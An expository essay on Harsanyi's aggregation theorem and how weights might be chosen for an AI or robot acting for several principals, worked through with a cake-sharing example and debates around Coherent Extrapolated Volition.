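# Harsanyi's Theorem and the Choice of Weights for an AI That Serves Several Principals

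## One agent, several principals: the problem and the basic terms

An agent such as a corporation, a robot or a piece of software may act for several people, companies or states, called its *principals*. Their interests will sometimes conflict, so the agent needs a way to decide how much each of them counts. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the agent's choices are consistent and respect whatever its principals all agree on, its objective must be a weighted sum of their utilities. The agent multiplies each principal's utility by a number, called that principal's *weight*, adds up the results, and chooses whatever makes the total largest. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the later theorems that build on it determine the weights, which are most of what principals with different goals would argue about.

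Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the problem with two cases. In the first, two nations, which may be allies or adversaries, are deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. The system will have to compromise when their wishes conflict, so they need a way to specify how far each nation's principles govern it. In the second, a couple buys a household robot and eventually gives it conflicting commands. Critch grants that getting a machine to do what a single person wants is already difficult. He supposes that someone eventually solves that problem, and asks what problems remain when the machine serves two people.

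### Why the question came up for AI

Critch worries that if nations cannot agree on what a shared system should do, each could build its own, starting an arms race that leaves them less time to make their systems safe. He thinks institutions that understand the risks have a large incentive to cooperate, but they will do so only if joint ownership is attractive to each side and the terms are not too painful to negotiate. This is a reason to care about weights that doesn't depend on any particular view of justice. On Critch's account, the question of whose values the shared machine *ought* to serve is moot if the parties would reject the answer and so never share a machine.

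Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give tamer examples of the same situation: office software controlled jointly by a team, domestic robots that belong to a whole family, and a web security system shared by several companies or nations. In each case the parties could buy their own instead, so they will share only if the deal is good enough.

In an older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a superintelligent AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. In one thought experiment, he asks what advice you would give the people writing the AI if you found their values monstrous. They would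 never listen if you told them to adopt your values, but they might if you told them to include everyone, which is also the advice you would want to follow yourself.

Yudkowsky's later write-up, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explicitly gives equal weight to the extrapolated wishes of every living person. It defends this partly on the ground that equal weighting is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can converge on because it stands out. A commenter on the page disagreed. Someone rich could argue for weights that follow current influence, someone old-fashioned for counting every human who has ever lived, and someone with many children for counting future generations, and the commenter doubted that any of these stands out enough to end the argument. The commenter added that if the goal is to prevent a fight, the default would seem to be giving each person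 enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, whereas equal weights would take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The commenter seems right that treating people as equals and keeping everyone cooperating are separate aims, which can call for different weights.

### Utility and gambles

The weights multiply utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a *utility function* as one that assigns a number to each possible consequence, with higher numbers for consequences the person prefers. A *gamble* assigns probabilities to consequences. Its *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability.

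In Critch and Russell's working example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give a whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Alice's utility is 0 if she gets none, 20 if she gets half and 30 if she gets all of it. Bob has the same utilities for his own share, and neither of them cares how much the other gets. A coin flip for the whole cake is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 to Alice, so she prefers half the cake, which is worth 20.

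In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other *ordinalists* held that our only evidence about utility is people's choices, which show only an order of preference. Alice picks the whole cake over the half and the half over nothing, and any rising series of numbers fits that order. The series 0, 10, 30 fits as well as 0, 20, 30. But with the new numbers, the coin flip between the whole cake and nothing, still at 15, beats the half cake, now at 10. If utility were only an order, the advice to maximise expected utility would depend on which numbers somebody happened to write down.

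The solution is to look at choices between gambles. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann rediscovered it and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the method in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. To apply it to Alice, we pick two outcomes and give the one she prefers a higher number, say 0 for no cake and 30 for the whole cake. We then offer her a choice between half a cake for certain and a lottery that yields the whole cake with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. When *p* is tiny she takes the half, and when *p* is nearly 1 she takes the lottery. If she is indifferent at *p* = 2/3, the half cake must have utility 2/3 × 30 = 20. On this scale, a utility of 20 means that Alice will give up half a cake for any chance of the whole that is better than two in three.

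The method assumes that Alice ranks gambles by their expected utility, and not everybody has to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences allow it. Schwarz lists five conditions:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles, if only to say that she is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences don't run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C falls between A and B in her ranking, and another falls between B and C. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps all odds.
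- *Independence*: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a lottery with some chance of A at least as much as a lottery with the same chance of B, when both lead to the same C otherwise.
- *Reduction*: she cares about the final probabilities of the rewards, however many stages the lottery has.

If and only if her preferences meet all five, there is a utility function that represents them in the way the cake numbers represent Alice's. Actual people's preferences often don't meet them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and he notes that experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like this many times. So the principals in these theorems are idealised versions of people, and somebody has to adjust real people's preferences to meet the conditions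 before weighting can start.

### The free zero and the free unit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that the utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary. If U represents Alice's preferences, so does V = *a*U + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The expected value of V is *a* times the expected value of U, plus *b*, so whichever gamble has the higher expected U also has the higher expected V.

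Temperature works the same way, as Schwarz points out. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes. Since 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F, "twice as hot" is true on one scale and false on the other, so it isn't a fact about the weather. But ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 15 °C, and the step from 50 °F to 68 °F is likewise twice the step from 50 °F to 59 °F.

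If we multiply Alice's utilities by 10 and add 100, they change from 0, 20 and 30 to 100, 300 and 400. The first half of the cake now adds 200 instead of 20, and the second half adds 100 instead of 10, so the first half still adds twice as much as the second. That ratio is a fact about Alice, but the 20 depends on the scale we chose, and so does its equality with Bob's 20. If Alice and Bob have identical numbers, they would accept the same gambles over cake, but one of them might be starving and the other barely interested.

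### What the robot can achieve

A *policy* specifies what the agent does after anything it might observe. A policy gives each principal some expected utility, so with two principals it corresponds to a point on a graph. The points for all possible policies make up the *feasible set*. The robot's three outcomes are the points (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), with Alice's expected utility first.

Critch also assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose, once and for all, between policies. This fills in the graph. If the robot splits the cake with probability ½ and otherwise gives Alice everything, the result is (25, 10), halfway along the straight line from (20, 20) to (30, 0). Since a lottery between any two reachable points reaches every point on the line between them, the feasible set has no dents or holes in it. Mathematicians call such a set *convex*.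 Here it is a triangle:

```
Bob
 30 |o
 25 |    .   *
 20 |        .       o
 15 |            .     *
 10 |                .   *
  5 |                    . *
  0 +------------------------o
     0       10      20      30   Alice

o  the three outcomes
*  lotteries between the split and giving one person everything
.  lotteries between all for Alice and all for Bob
```

Some of these points are worse than others for both principals. Tossing a coin for the whole cake gives (15, 15), while splitting it gives each of them 5 more. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if it "cannot be improved upon for one principal without making sacrifices for another" (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). The points these policies reach form the *Pareto frontier*. For the cake, the frontier is the bent line from (0, 30) through (20, 20)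 to (30, 0). Every point on the dotted edge except its two ends lies below the frontier.

(Critch's definition from 2017 is slightly weaker. It rules out a policy only if some other policy is better for *both* principals. With the cake this makes no difference. It matters when a principal's weight is zero, because an agent that ignores Bob entirely has no reason to give him even what would cost Alice nothing.)

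Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Giving Alice the whole cake every time is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Bob hurts her. Critch notes that a policy that serves only one of his two nations is also Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect both nations to agree to it.

### The weighted sum

Write U₁ for Alice's utility, U₂ for Bob's, and w₁ and w₂ for their weights, which are not negative and add up to 1. The robot maximises the expected value of

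w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w₁, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30w₂, and splitting it scores 20w₁ + 20w₂, which is always 20 because the weights sum to 1. Critch and Russell work out in an appendix that the split scores highest when w₁ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 Alice gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does. A party that bargains its weight up from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore gains nothing, but going from 0.65 to 0.68 gets it the other half of the cake.

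The weights set an exchange rate between Alice's utility and Bob's. With w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 2/3, the robot will take one unit from Bob only if Alice gains at least two. On the graph, moving from (0, 30) to (20, 20) gives Alice exactly two units for each unit Bob loses, so every point on that segment of the frontier ties for best. A lottery such as (10, 25) can therefore maximize the weighted sum, but only at this value of w₁, and even then the other points on the segment do equally well.

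So far we have assumed that Alice's numbers run from 0 to 30. If we rewrite them as 0, 200 and 300 and leave Bob's unchanged, they describe the same preferences. But with equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake now scores 150, splitting it scores 110, and giving it to Bob scores 15, so Alice gets everything. Restoring the old behaviour requires dividing her weight relative to Bob's by ten, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody has chosen the units.

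People who have tried to apply the theorem to an AI that serves everyone run into this problem quickly. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers Yudkowsky's proposal and concludes that the AI must maximise a sum of everyone's utilities with "some set of scalars" in front of them. It advises agreeing on a way to normalise the utility functions (put them on a common scale) and then adding them, but it doesn't specify which way. In the comments, people disagreed about what the scalars are for. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's scheme was more about cooperation and bargaining than altruism, in which case nobody with the power to shut the project down can expect to lose by it. Another replied with the case of a kidnapper who would be worse off if the person he had enslaved went free.

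When principals have the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, the theorems give the objective the form w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with one more term for each additional principal. What determines the weights?

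## Harsanyi's theorem: premises, proof and what it leaves open

Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with a dispute in welfare economics. Economists of Pareto's school had attacked the idea that social welfare is the sum of everybody's happiness, because adding happiness requires measuring it and comparing it between people. Abram Bergson instead proposed a *social welfare function*, whose mathematical form each person could choose according to their own ethical or political judgements. One person might multiply the utilities together, and another might look only at the lowest. Harsanyi proved that if we accept a few mild-looking premises, the function has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and only the weights remain to be chosen.

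### What the theorem assumes

Harsanyi was thinking of a society and someone judging what is good for it, but the theorem also applies to a robot and its principals. It concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which are gambles whose probabilities everyone knows.

- *Consistent principals*: each principal's preferences over lotteries meet the five conditions of the previous section, so a utility function represents them. Call these functions U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ.
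- *Consistent agent*: the agent's own preferences over the same lotteries meet the five conditions too. Call its utility function W.
- *Pareto indifference*: whenever every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

It follows that there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The constant makes no difference to any choice, and the numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, also state the converse, that if W has this form, Pareto indifference holds whatever the weights are. The premises therefore don't determine the weights, since every choice of weights satisfies them. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, likewise write that Harsanyi "does not identify the weights".

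Since everyone knows the probabilities, the principals can't disagree about how likely each outcome of a lottery is. The theorem depends on this and fails in general when their beliefs differ.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests that the theorem might apply to the EU deciding for its member states, a family deciding for its members, a person deciding for their future selves, and an AI acting for a collection of humans. He warns that it isn't always obvious whether the theorem fits, because some groups may have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any member. Pareto indifference is the wrong premise for such groups.

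### The proof

Take two principals, Alice and Bob. For any lottery p, write U₁(p) and U₂(p) for their expected utilities and W(p) for the agent's.

**Step 1: the agent's utility depends only on Alice's and Bob's.** Suppose two lotteries p and q give Alice the same expected utility and give Bob the same expected utility. Then Alice and Bob are each indifferent between p and q, so by Pareto indifference the agent is too, and W(p) = W(q). The pair (U₁(p), U₂(p)) therefore determines W(p), and we can write W(p) = F(U₁(p), U₂(p)) for some function F.

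**Step 2: mixing two lotteries mixes their utilities.** Suppose a fair coin decides between p and q. Alice's expected utility is then halfway between U₁(p) and U₁(q). The same holds for Bob, and for the agent, because we assumed that its preferences are consistent in the same way. So F at the midpoint between the points for p and q on the graph of utilities is the average of F at those two points. With a biased coin, the same argument shows that F at any other point on the line between them is the corresponding weighted average.

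**Step 3: F is a weighted sum plus a constant.** We can picture F as a height above each point of the graph. By step 2, this height changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the surface is a plane, possibly tilted, with height a₁x + a₂y + b. Substituting U₁(p) for x and U₂(p) for y gives the theorem. The same argument works in more dimensions when there are more than two principals.

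Step 2 rules out multiplying utilities. If Alice gets the whole cake, the pair is (30, 0) and the product is 0. The product is also 0 if Bob gets it. A coin toss between the two gives the pair (15, 15), whose product is 225, but it should be 0, the average of the two products.

To see what Pareto indifference adds, suppose that the robot can also throw the cake in the bin, which gives the pair (0, 0). One lottery gives the whole cake to Alice or Bob on a coin toss, and is worth 15 to each of them. Another splits the cake with probability ¾ and bins it with probability ¼, and is worth ¾ × 20 = 15 to each. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the lotteries, so the robot has to be indifferent too. A robot that judges an outcome by the utility of whoever gets less isn't indifferent. It gives the split 20 and the other three outcomes 0, so it values the coin toss at 0 and the second lottery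 at 15. If we lowered the chance of a split to 0.7, it would still prefer the second lottery, even though that lottery would be worth only 14 to each of them and both would prefer the coin toss.

(If we take the bin away, no two different lotteries leave both Alice and Bob indifferent. Pareto indifference then excludes nothing, and the robot that looks at whoever gets less behaves exactly like a robot with equal weights. The theorem becomes restrictive only when there are more outcomes.)

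*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives another explanation of where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither cares for coconuts. The first lottery has an even chance of giving both of them the fruit they like, and otherwise gives both a coconut. The second always gives one of them the fruit they like and the other a coconut, with a coin toss deciding who is lucky. In both lotteries Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them and must be equally good overall. If we set the value of both getting coconuts to zero, half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing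 each alone.

### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

Harsanyi defined each person's weight as the value of W when that person's utility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, which assumes that some lottery produces those utilities. No lottery does so for the robot without a bin, because the point (1, 0) lies outside the triangle of utility pairs it can achieve. And if two principals have identical preferences, no lottery can give one of them 1 and the other 0, however many outcomes there are.

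The theorem still holds. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, notes that Harsanyi's proof made implicit assumptions that the result doesn't need, and gives a straightforward proof without them. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports that most of the early proofs assumed that particular combinations of utilities were attainable, an assumption that also turned out to be unnecessary. Peter Hammond published a simpler proof in 1992, which inspired Hänni's. Hänni writes each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the agent's list were not a weighted sum of the principals' lists plus a constant, then by linear algebra we could move a little probability from some outcomes to others and change the agent's expected utility without changing any principal's, which would violate Pareto indifference. This proof doesn't need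 a lottery that gives one person utility 1 and the rest 0.

### Why the weights should be positive

The premises so far don't require the agent to act in its principals' interests. Hänni points out that an agent whose utility is *minus* the sum of everyone's utilities also satisfies Pareto indifference. When Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two options, so is this robot, but otherwise it works against them, for example by throwing the cake in the bin.

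Harsanyi used the indifference condition and, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, suggested a stronger one in a footnote. Pivato describes the effects of stronger conditions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the agent must rank p at least as high as q whenever every principal does, no weight is negative. *Strong Pareto* also requires the agent to strictly prefer p when every principal ranks p at least as high as q and at least one strictly prefers it. All the weights are then positive.

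In the cake example, Alice prefers getting the whole cake to having it thrown away, and Bob gets nothing either way, so by strong Pareto the robot must prefer to give it to her. The robot's utility differs by 30a₁ between the two outcomes, so a₁ must be greater than zero. This argument needs a pair of options that matters to Alice and to nobody else. When there is no such pair, we can still choose weights that aren't negative, but other weights may describe the same agent. For example, if Alice and Bob had the same utility function, 3U₁ − U₂ would equal U₁ + U₂.

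### Pareto-optimal policies and the supporting line

Critch and Russell credit Harsanyi with a slightly different claim, that when the principals share their beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities with fixed weights. Harsanyi assumes that the agent has consistent preferences over all lotteries and derives their form. The result about policies assumes nothing about the agent's preferences. It starts with a Pareto optimal policy and finds weights for which that policy maximises the sum.

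For any weights, the points on the graph with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum corresponds to a parallel line further up and to the right. To maximise the sum, we slide the line outwards until it is about to leave the triangle of achievable points. Mathematicians call the line in that final position a *supporting line*, and the robot's best policies are at the points where it touches the triangle.

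Why does every Pareto-optimal point have a supporting line? Call the point P. The points that are better than P for both principals fill the quarter of the plane above P and to its right, and none of them is achievable. This region is convex, and so is the feasible set, since the robot can use lotteries. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and here the line has to run through P. It can't slope upwards, because then it would cut into the region above and to the right. So it has the form w₁x + w₂y = c, with neither weight negative, and no achievable point lies beyond it. (With more than two principals, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. Border used a hyperplane of this kind to prove Harsanyi's theorem.)

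The argument fails if the feasible set isn't convex. Suppose the cake crumbles when the robot cuts it, so that half is worth only 12, and the robot can't use lotteries. Splitting the cake is still Pareto optimal, since each alternative leaves somebody with nothing. But splitting scores 12 under any weights that add up to 1, while giving the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight scores at least 15, so no weights lead to a split. If the robot can use lotteries, a coin toss for the whole cake is worth 15 to each person, so splitting is no longer Pareto optimal.

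Conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, because any change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum. If a weight is zero, this can fail. Suppose there is also a biscuit that only Bob likes, and Bob's weight is zero. The robot gives Alice the cake and may throw the biscuit away, because giving it to Bob adds nothing to its score. That policy isn't Pareto optimal in the usual sense, only under the weaker definition in Critch's 2017 paper. Critch and Russell use the usual definition but let weights be zero, so their "if and only if" is slightly too strong. Requiring positive weights makes it correct, because the feasible set in their setting has finitely many corners and flat sides, so positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal point. A curved frontier can end at a point that we reach only by giving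 one principal a weight of zero.

The two results also differ in what they imply for an agent that faces many decisions. Under Harsanyi's premises, one set of weights covers all of them. If we know only that each choice is Pareto optimal when taken alone, the weights can change from one choice to the next. Suppose an agent always chooses the policy that maximises the lower of the two principals' expected utilities. If it has to award a prize worth 30 to Alice or 30 to Bob, it tosses a fair coin, which maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. If the prize is worth 40 to Alice and 10 to Bob, it gives Alice the prize with probability 1/5, so that each of them expects 8. This maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are 1/5 on Alice and 4/5 on Bob.

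### What the cake leaves open

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything except who should have the cake. We can read the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 for Alice's weight off the graph. The edge from (0, 30) to (20, 20) falls by one unit for every two units it moves to the right, and the edge from (20, 20) to (30, 0) falls by two units for every one. A line steeper than the upper edge and less steep than the lower one touches the triangle only at the split. When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the line lies along the upper edge, so all the points on that edge tie.

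A robot satisfies Harsanyi's premises whichever side of these thresholds its weights fall on, even if it always gives everything to Bob. If that robot's weight on Alice is small but positive, it also satisfies strong Pareto. In the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a reader pointed out that giving the AI one person's utility function would still satisfy the post's axioms, and the reply conceded this. Such an AI maximises a weighted sum in which every weight but one is zero, so requiring a weighted sum doesn't rule out every bad way of combining people's preferences.

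Robots with different weights also can look the same until circumstances change. Suppose somebody loses the knife:

| Alice's weight | With a knife | Without a knife |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | all to Bob | all to Bob |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | split | all to Bob |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | split | all to Alice |
| above 2/3 | all to Alice | all to Alice |

Alice and Bob might watch the robot split cakes for years without learning whether Alice's weight is 0.4 or 0.6. The robot would rank "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" in opposite orders under the two weights, but this difference matters only when Alice and Bob can't compromise.

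In other cases, different weights lead to exactly the same decisions. Suppose a third principal, Carol, wants exactly what Alice wants, so her utility is also 0, 20 or 30 depending on how much cake *Alice* gets. Since U₁ and U₃ are the same function, the robot's objective depends only on the sum of Alice's and Carol's weights. It would make the same decisions if Alice had weight 0.5 and Carol had 0 as it would if their weights were swapped. If Carol instead wanted exactly the reverse of what Alice wants, with utility 30 − U₁, only the difference between their weights would matter. With equal weights, their preferences would cancel out and have no effect on the robot's decisions.

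Pivato excludes such cases with a condition called *independent prospects*, which requires that for each principal there are two lotteries that this principal ranks differently and everyone else is indifferent between. Under this condition, only one set of weights fits a given agent's preferences, apart from scaling all the weights by a common factor, but we still have to decide which agent to build.

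In a negotiation, Alice and Carol have no reason to quarrel over how to divide their combined weight. But Bob has good reason to object to giving each of the three a weight of 1/3, because the interest in Alice's having cake would then get 2/3, the threshold at which the robot may give her all of it.

Amartya Sen also objected, as Mongin discusses, that the theorem starts from one fixed list of utility functions, so the weights may depend on that list. If Alice lost her taste for cake, we could give her a different weight without violating any premise. Sen thought a proper argument for utilitarianism should fix the weights before anyone knows what people want. Mongin responds with a version of the theorem that covers every possible list of utility functions. He adds a condition that the ranking of two options may depend only on the utilities people get from those two options, and then a single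 set of weights applies to every list. Mongin notes that making those weights equal takes a separate requirement of symmetry between people.

### Applying the theorem to an AI for humanity

In the forum post on Yudkowsky's proposal, Alex Mennen uses premises that sound harder to reject than Harsanyi's. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI have consistent preferences, that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does, and that everyone strictly prefers the same option in at least one pair.

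Harsanyi's condition follows from these. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B, and that everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a tiny chance of C into A, and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so by continuity the AI can't prefer B to A. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that the AI can't prefer A to B either, so it must be indifferent.

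Mennen considers whether an AI could harmlessly have a preference of its own about things nobody else cares about. It could if it used the preference only to break ties. But if the preference has any strength, the AI will sometimes pick B when everybody would be slightly better off under A. Mennen makes the same argument against adding a term for equality to the AI's objective. He says that people are usually risk averse and that their utility functions already reflect this. The cake example supports him to some extent. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake without any special concern for equality, because the second half is worth less to each person than the first. But if Alice's weight is 0.7, the robot gives her the whole cake, which is consistent with the premises.

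One commenter thought that Mennen was overselling the theorem. When somebody dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument, we should ask which premise they reject rather than tell them "it's maths". The commenter also pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, which the post hadn't originally stated. If the AI serves whoever is alive on some future date, people have a motive to have more children with values like their own and, as another reader added, to kill people whose values are different. Mennen accepted that the assumption was needed and added it to the post. Fixing the list of people in advance would remove these motives, but somebody would have to choose the date, and that choice would determine who gets a weight of zero.

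Real people also don't always have complete preferences. Someone choosing between two careers or two policies may be neither able to rank them nor indifferent between them. Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. They represent each person by a set of utility functions, and the person prefers p to q only when every function in the set agrees. If the agent respects unanimous preferences, then, under a technical condition, each utility function it uses is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights. Someone therefore has to choose a utility function from each person's set as well as the weights.

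### Fair coins and flat frontiers

The best-known objection to the theorem is to the premise that the agent itself has expected-utility preferences. Mongin traces the objection to Peter Diamond, who published it in 1967. Suppose the robot has one cake that it can't divide, and it gives Alice and Bob equal weight. It is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob. Diamond thought tossing a coin could still be better than simply handing the cake to Alice, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. An agent that maximises expected utility must value the toss and handing the cake to Alice equally, because the toss's expected utility is the average of two equal numbers.

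Gustafsson and Kowalczyk classify this as a denial of Independence, one of the five conditions for consistent preferences. The robot is indifferent between "Alice gets the cake" and "Bob gets the cake". If each is mixed with an even chance of "Alice gets the cake", the first becomes a certainty that Alice gets it, and the second becomes a coin toss between Alice and Bob. By Independence, the robot must be indifferent between these too.

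A commenter on Mennen's post has a version with six hungry people and one slice of pie that nobody can divide. Rolling a die seems fair, although the six possible results are all equally unfair. If some of the six like pie more than others, the commenter adds, the roll comes out strictly worse than giving the slice to whoever likes it most. (This last point assumes that we have put everyone's utility on a common scale with equal weights. With other weights we can make all six results tie again, but those weights would be chosen to suit this particular pie.)

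Diamond's case is intuitive, but there are good replies to it. If Alice and Bob themselves care about fair treatment, then "Bob has no cake because he lost the toss" and "Bob has no cake because the robot didn't consider him" are different outcomes with different utilities for Bob. The robot can take account of that while satisfying all of Harsanyi's premises. Preferring the toss also causes a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose Alice wins. If the robot prefers tossing a coin to giving her the cake, it should now want to toss again, and again after that. To stop, it has to remember that Bob has already had his chance, so it must care about more than who ends up with the cake.

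Dropping the premise can also leave the principals worse off. A reply in the comments on Mennen's post imagines two people and three outcomes. The first person values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 4, 1 and 0. Their agent is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. An agent that protects whoever is worse off always chooses B, and each person gets 1. An agent that adds up their utilities chooses A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both prefer the agent that adds. Applying the result about Pareto-optimal policies to everything the agent will ever do gives the general version, which Critch and Russell prove as a corollary. When the principals share their beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises one weighted sum with the same weights at every step. So if the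 principals judge the whole policy in advance, we can drop the assumption that the agent has consistent preferences and still get fixed weights.

The rest of the objection concerns ties. Wei Dai's comment on Mennen's post gives the clearest example. One party gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other party feels the same about staples. If they don't build an AI together, they will probably fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. Dai asks for an AI that leaves neither party worse off in expectation than fighting would. An AI that is certain to make paperclips leaves the staple party with 0 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from fighting, and an AI that is certain to make staples does the same to the paperclip party. No split of the universe satisfies both, since each needs 90%. Only a lottery that gives each party at least a 30%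 chance meets Dai's condition. A 50/50 lottery, for example, gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The AI therefore has to prefer the lottery to both of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser does.

On the graph, the frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, the supporting line lies along the whole frontier, so the AI is indifferent between the 50/50 lottery and paperclips for certain. If one party has a weight of 0.51, the AI gives that party the universe. Dai argues that fairness or bargaining can lead to a point in the middle of a flat stretch of the frontier, but that no weights will make an AI *prefer* such a point.

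The other commenters got round this with a method that goes back to a suggestion of Yudkowsky's. The parties toss the coin first, and the result decides which AI they build, or what its utility function is. They build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that makes paperclips if the coin lands heads, and one that makes staples if it lands tails. Each party's expected utility is 0.5 before the toss, and the finished AI is consistent. The same method can reach any point on the frontier.

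Dai agreed that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the parties have to choose the lottery themselves and the AI they end up with doesn't embody what they jointly wanted. He argued that if you can carry out your preferences only by tossing a coin to pick an AI, they aren't expected-utility preferences.

Dai is right about the joint preferences, but two parties who want a deal may not mind. They need a policy that both accept, and "toss a coin, then build the winner's AI" is such a policy. It maximises the equally weighted sum, as does every other policy on that line. The example does show that weights alone don't specify what the agent should do on a flat stretch. The parties also have to agree on the odds. They have to trust each other to go through with the deal too, because once the coin has landed, the loser can expect 0 from the agreement and 0.3 from a fight.

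## What a weight contains: a unit of utility and a person's standing

Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten left her preferences unchanged but made a robot with equal weights give her the whole cake. A factor of three is enough to do this. Her utilities become 0, 60 and 90, so with weights of ½, giving her the whole cake scores 45 and splitting it scores 40. With her original utilities, the robot would make the same choices if her weight were ¾ and Bob's ¼.

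We can describe this robot in two ways. Perhaps it counts Alice and Bob equally and treats a unit on Alice's old scale as a gain three times as large as a unit on Bob's. Or perhaps it treats the units as the same size and counts Alice three times as much as Bob. A weight therefore combines two choices:

weight = scale × standing.

*Scale* converts a principal's utility into a unit that everyone shares. *Standing* is how much the principal counts after that conversion.

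The robot's choices depend only on the product, but people's reasons for preferring certain weights usually concern one factor or the other. Suppose Alice hasn't eaten since yesterday and Bob has just had lunch. Someone who thinks the cake would do her three times as much good has a reason to change her scale, but only until she eats. If Alice instead paid three quarters of the robot's price, and that justifies anything, it justifies a higher standing, which would still apply after she eats and when the robot chooses a film. Someone who records only the final weight of ¾ can't tell later whether it should change.

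Scale seems harder to determine than standing. If the principals are two countries, we might make standing proportional to population, which we know how to count. We have no similar procedure for finding how many units of Bob's utility equal one unit of Alice's.

Giving up on sums doesn't help. A robot that maximises the utility of whoever has less also depends on scale, and it depends on the zero points too, which make no difference to a sum. If we add 100 to each of Alice's original numbers, splitting the cake gives (120, 20) and handing it all to Bob gives (100, 30), so this robot gives Bob the whole cake. (The Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the principals' gains over their outside options, needs the zeros but no scale.)

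### Do utilities from gambles measure welfare?

We could fix the scale by how much good each outcome does each person, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure this, because they come from choices between gambles. Alice is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a 2/3 chance of the whole cake. Perhaps the second half would do her less good than the first, or perhaps both halves would do her equal good and she just dislikes risk. In either case, her utilities for no cake, half the cake and the whole cake are 0, 20 and 30.

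Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case where utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have five units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is ten in both cases, but an agent that adds utilities prefers the equal distribution. The agent therefore follows *prioritarianism*, which gives extra value to gains for people who are badly off, rather than utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. On Harsanyi's premises, the agent's attitude to inequality has to match people's attitude to risk, so if people are cautious about their own well-being, the agent favours equality.

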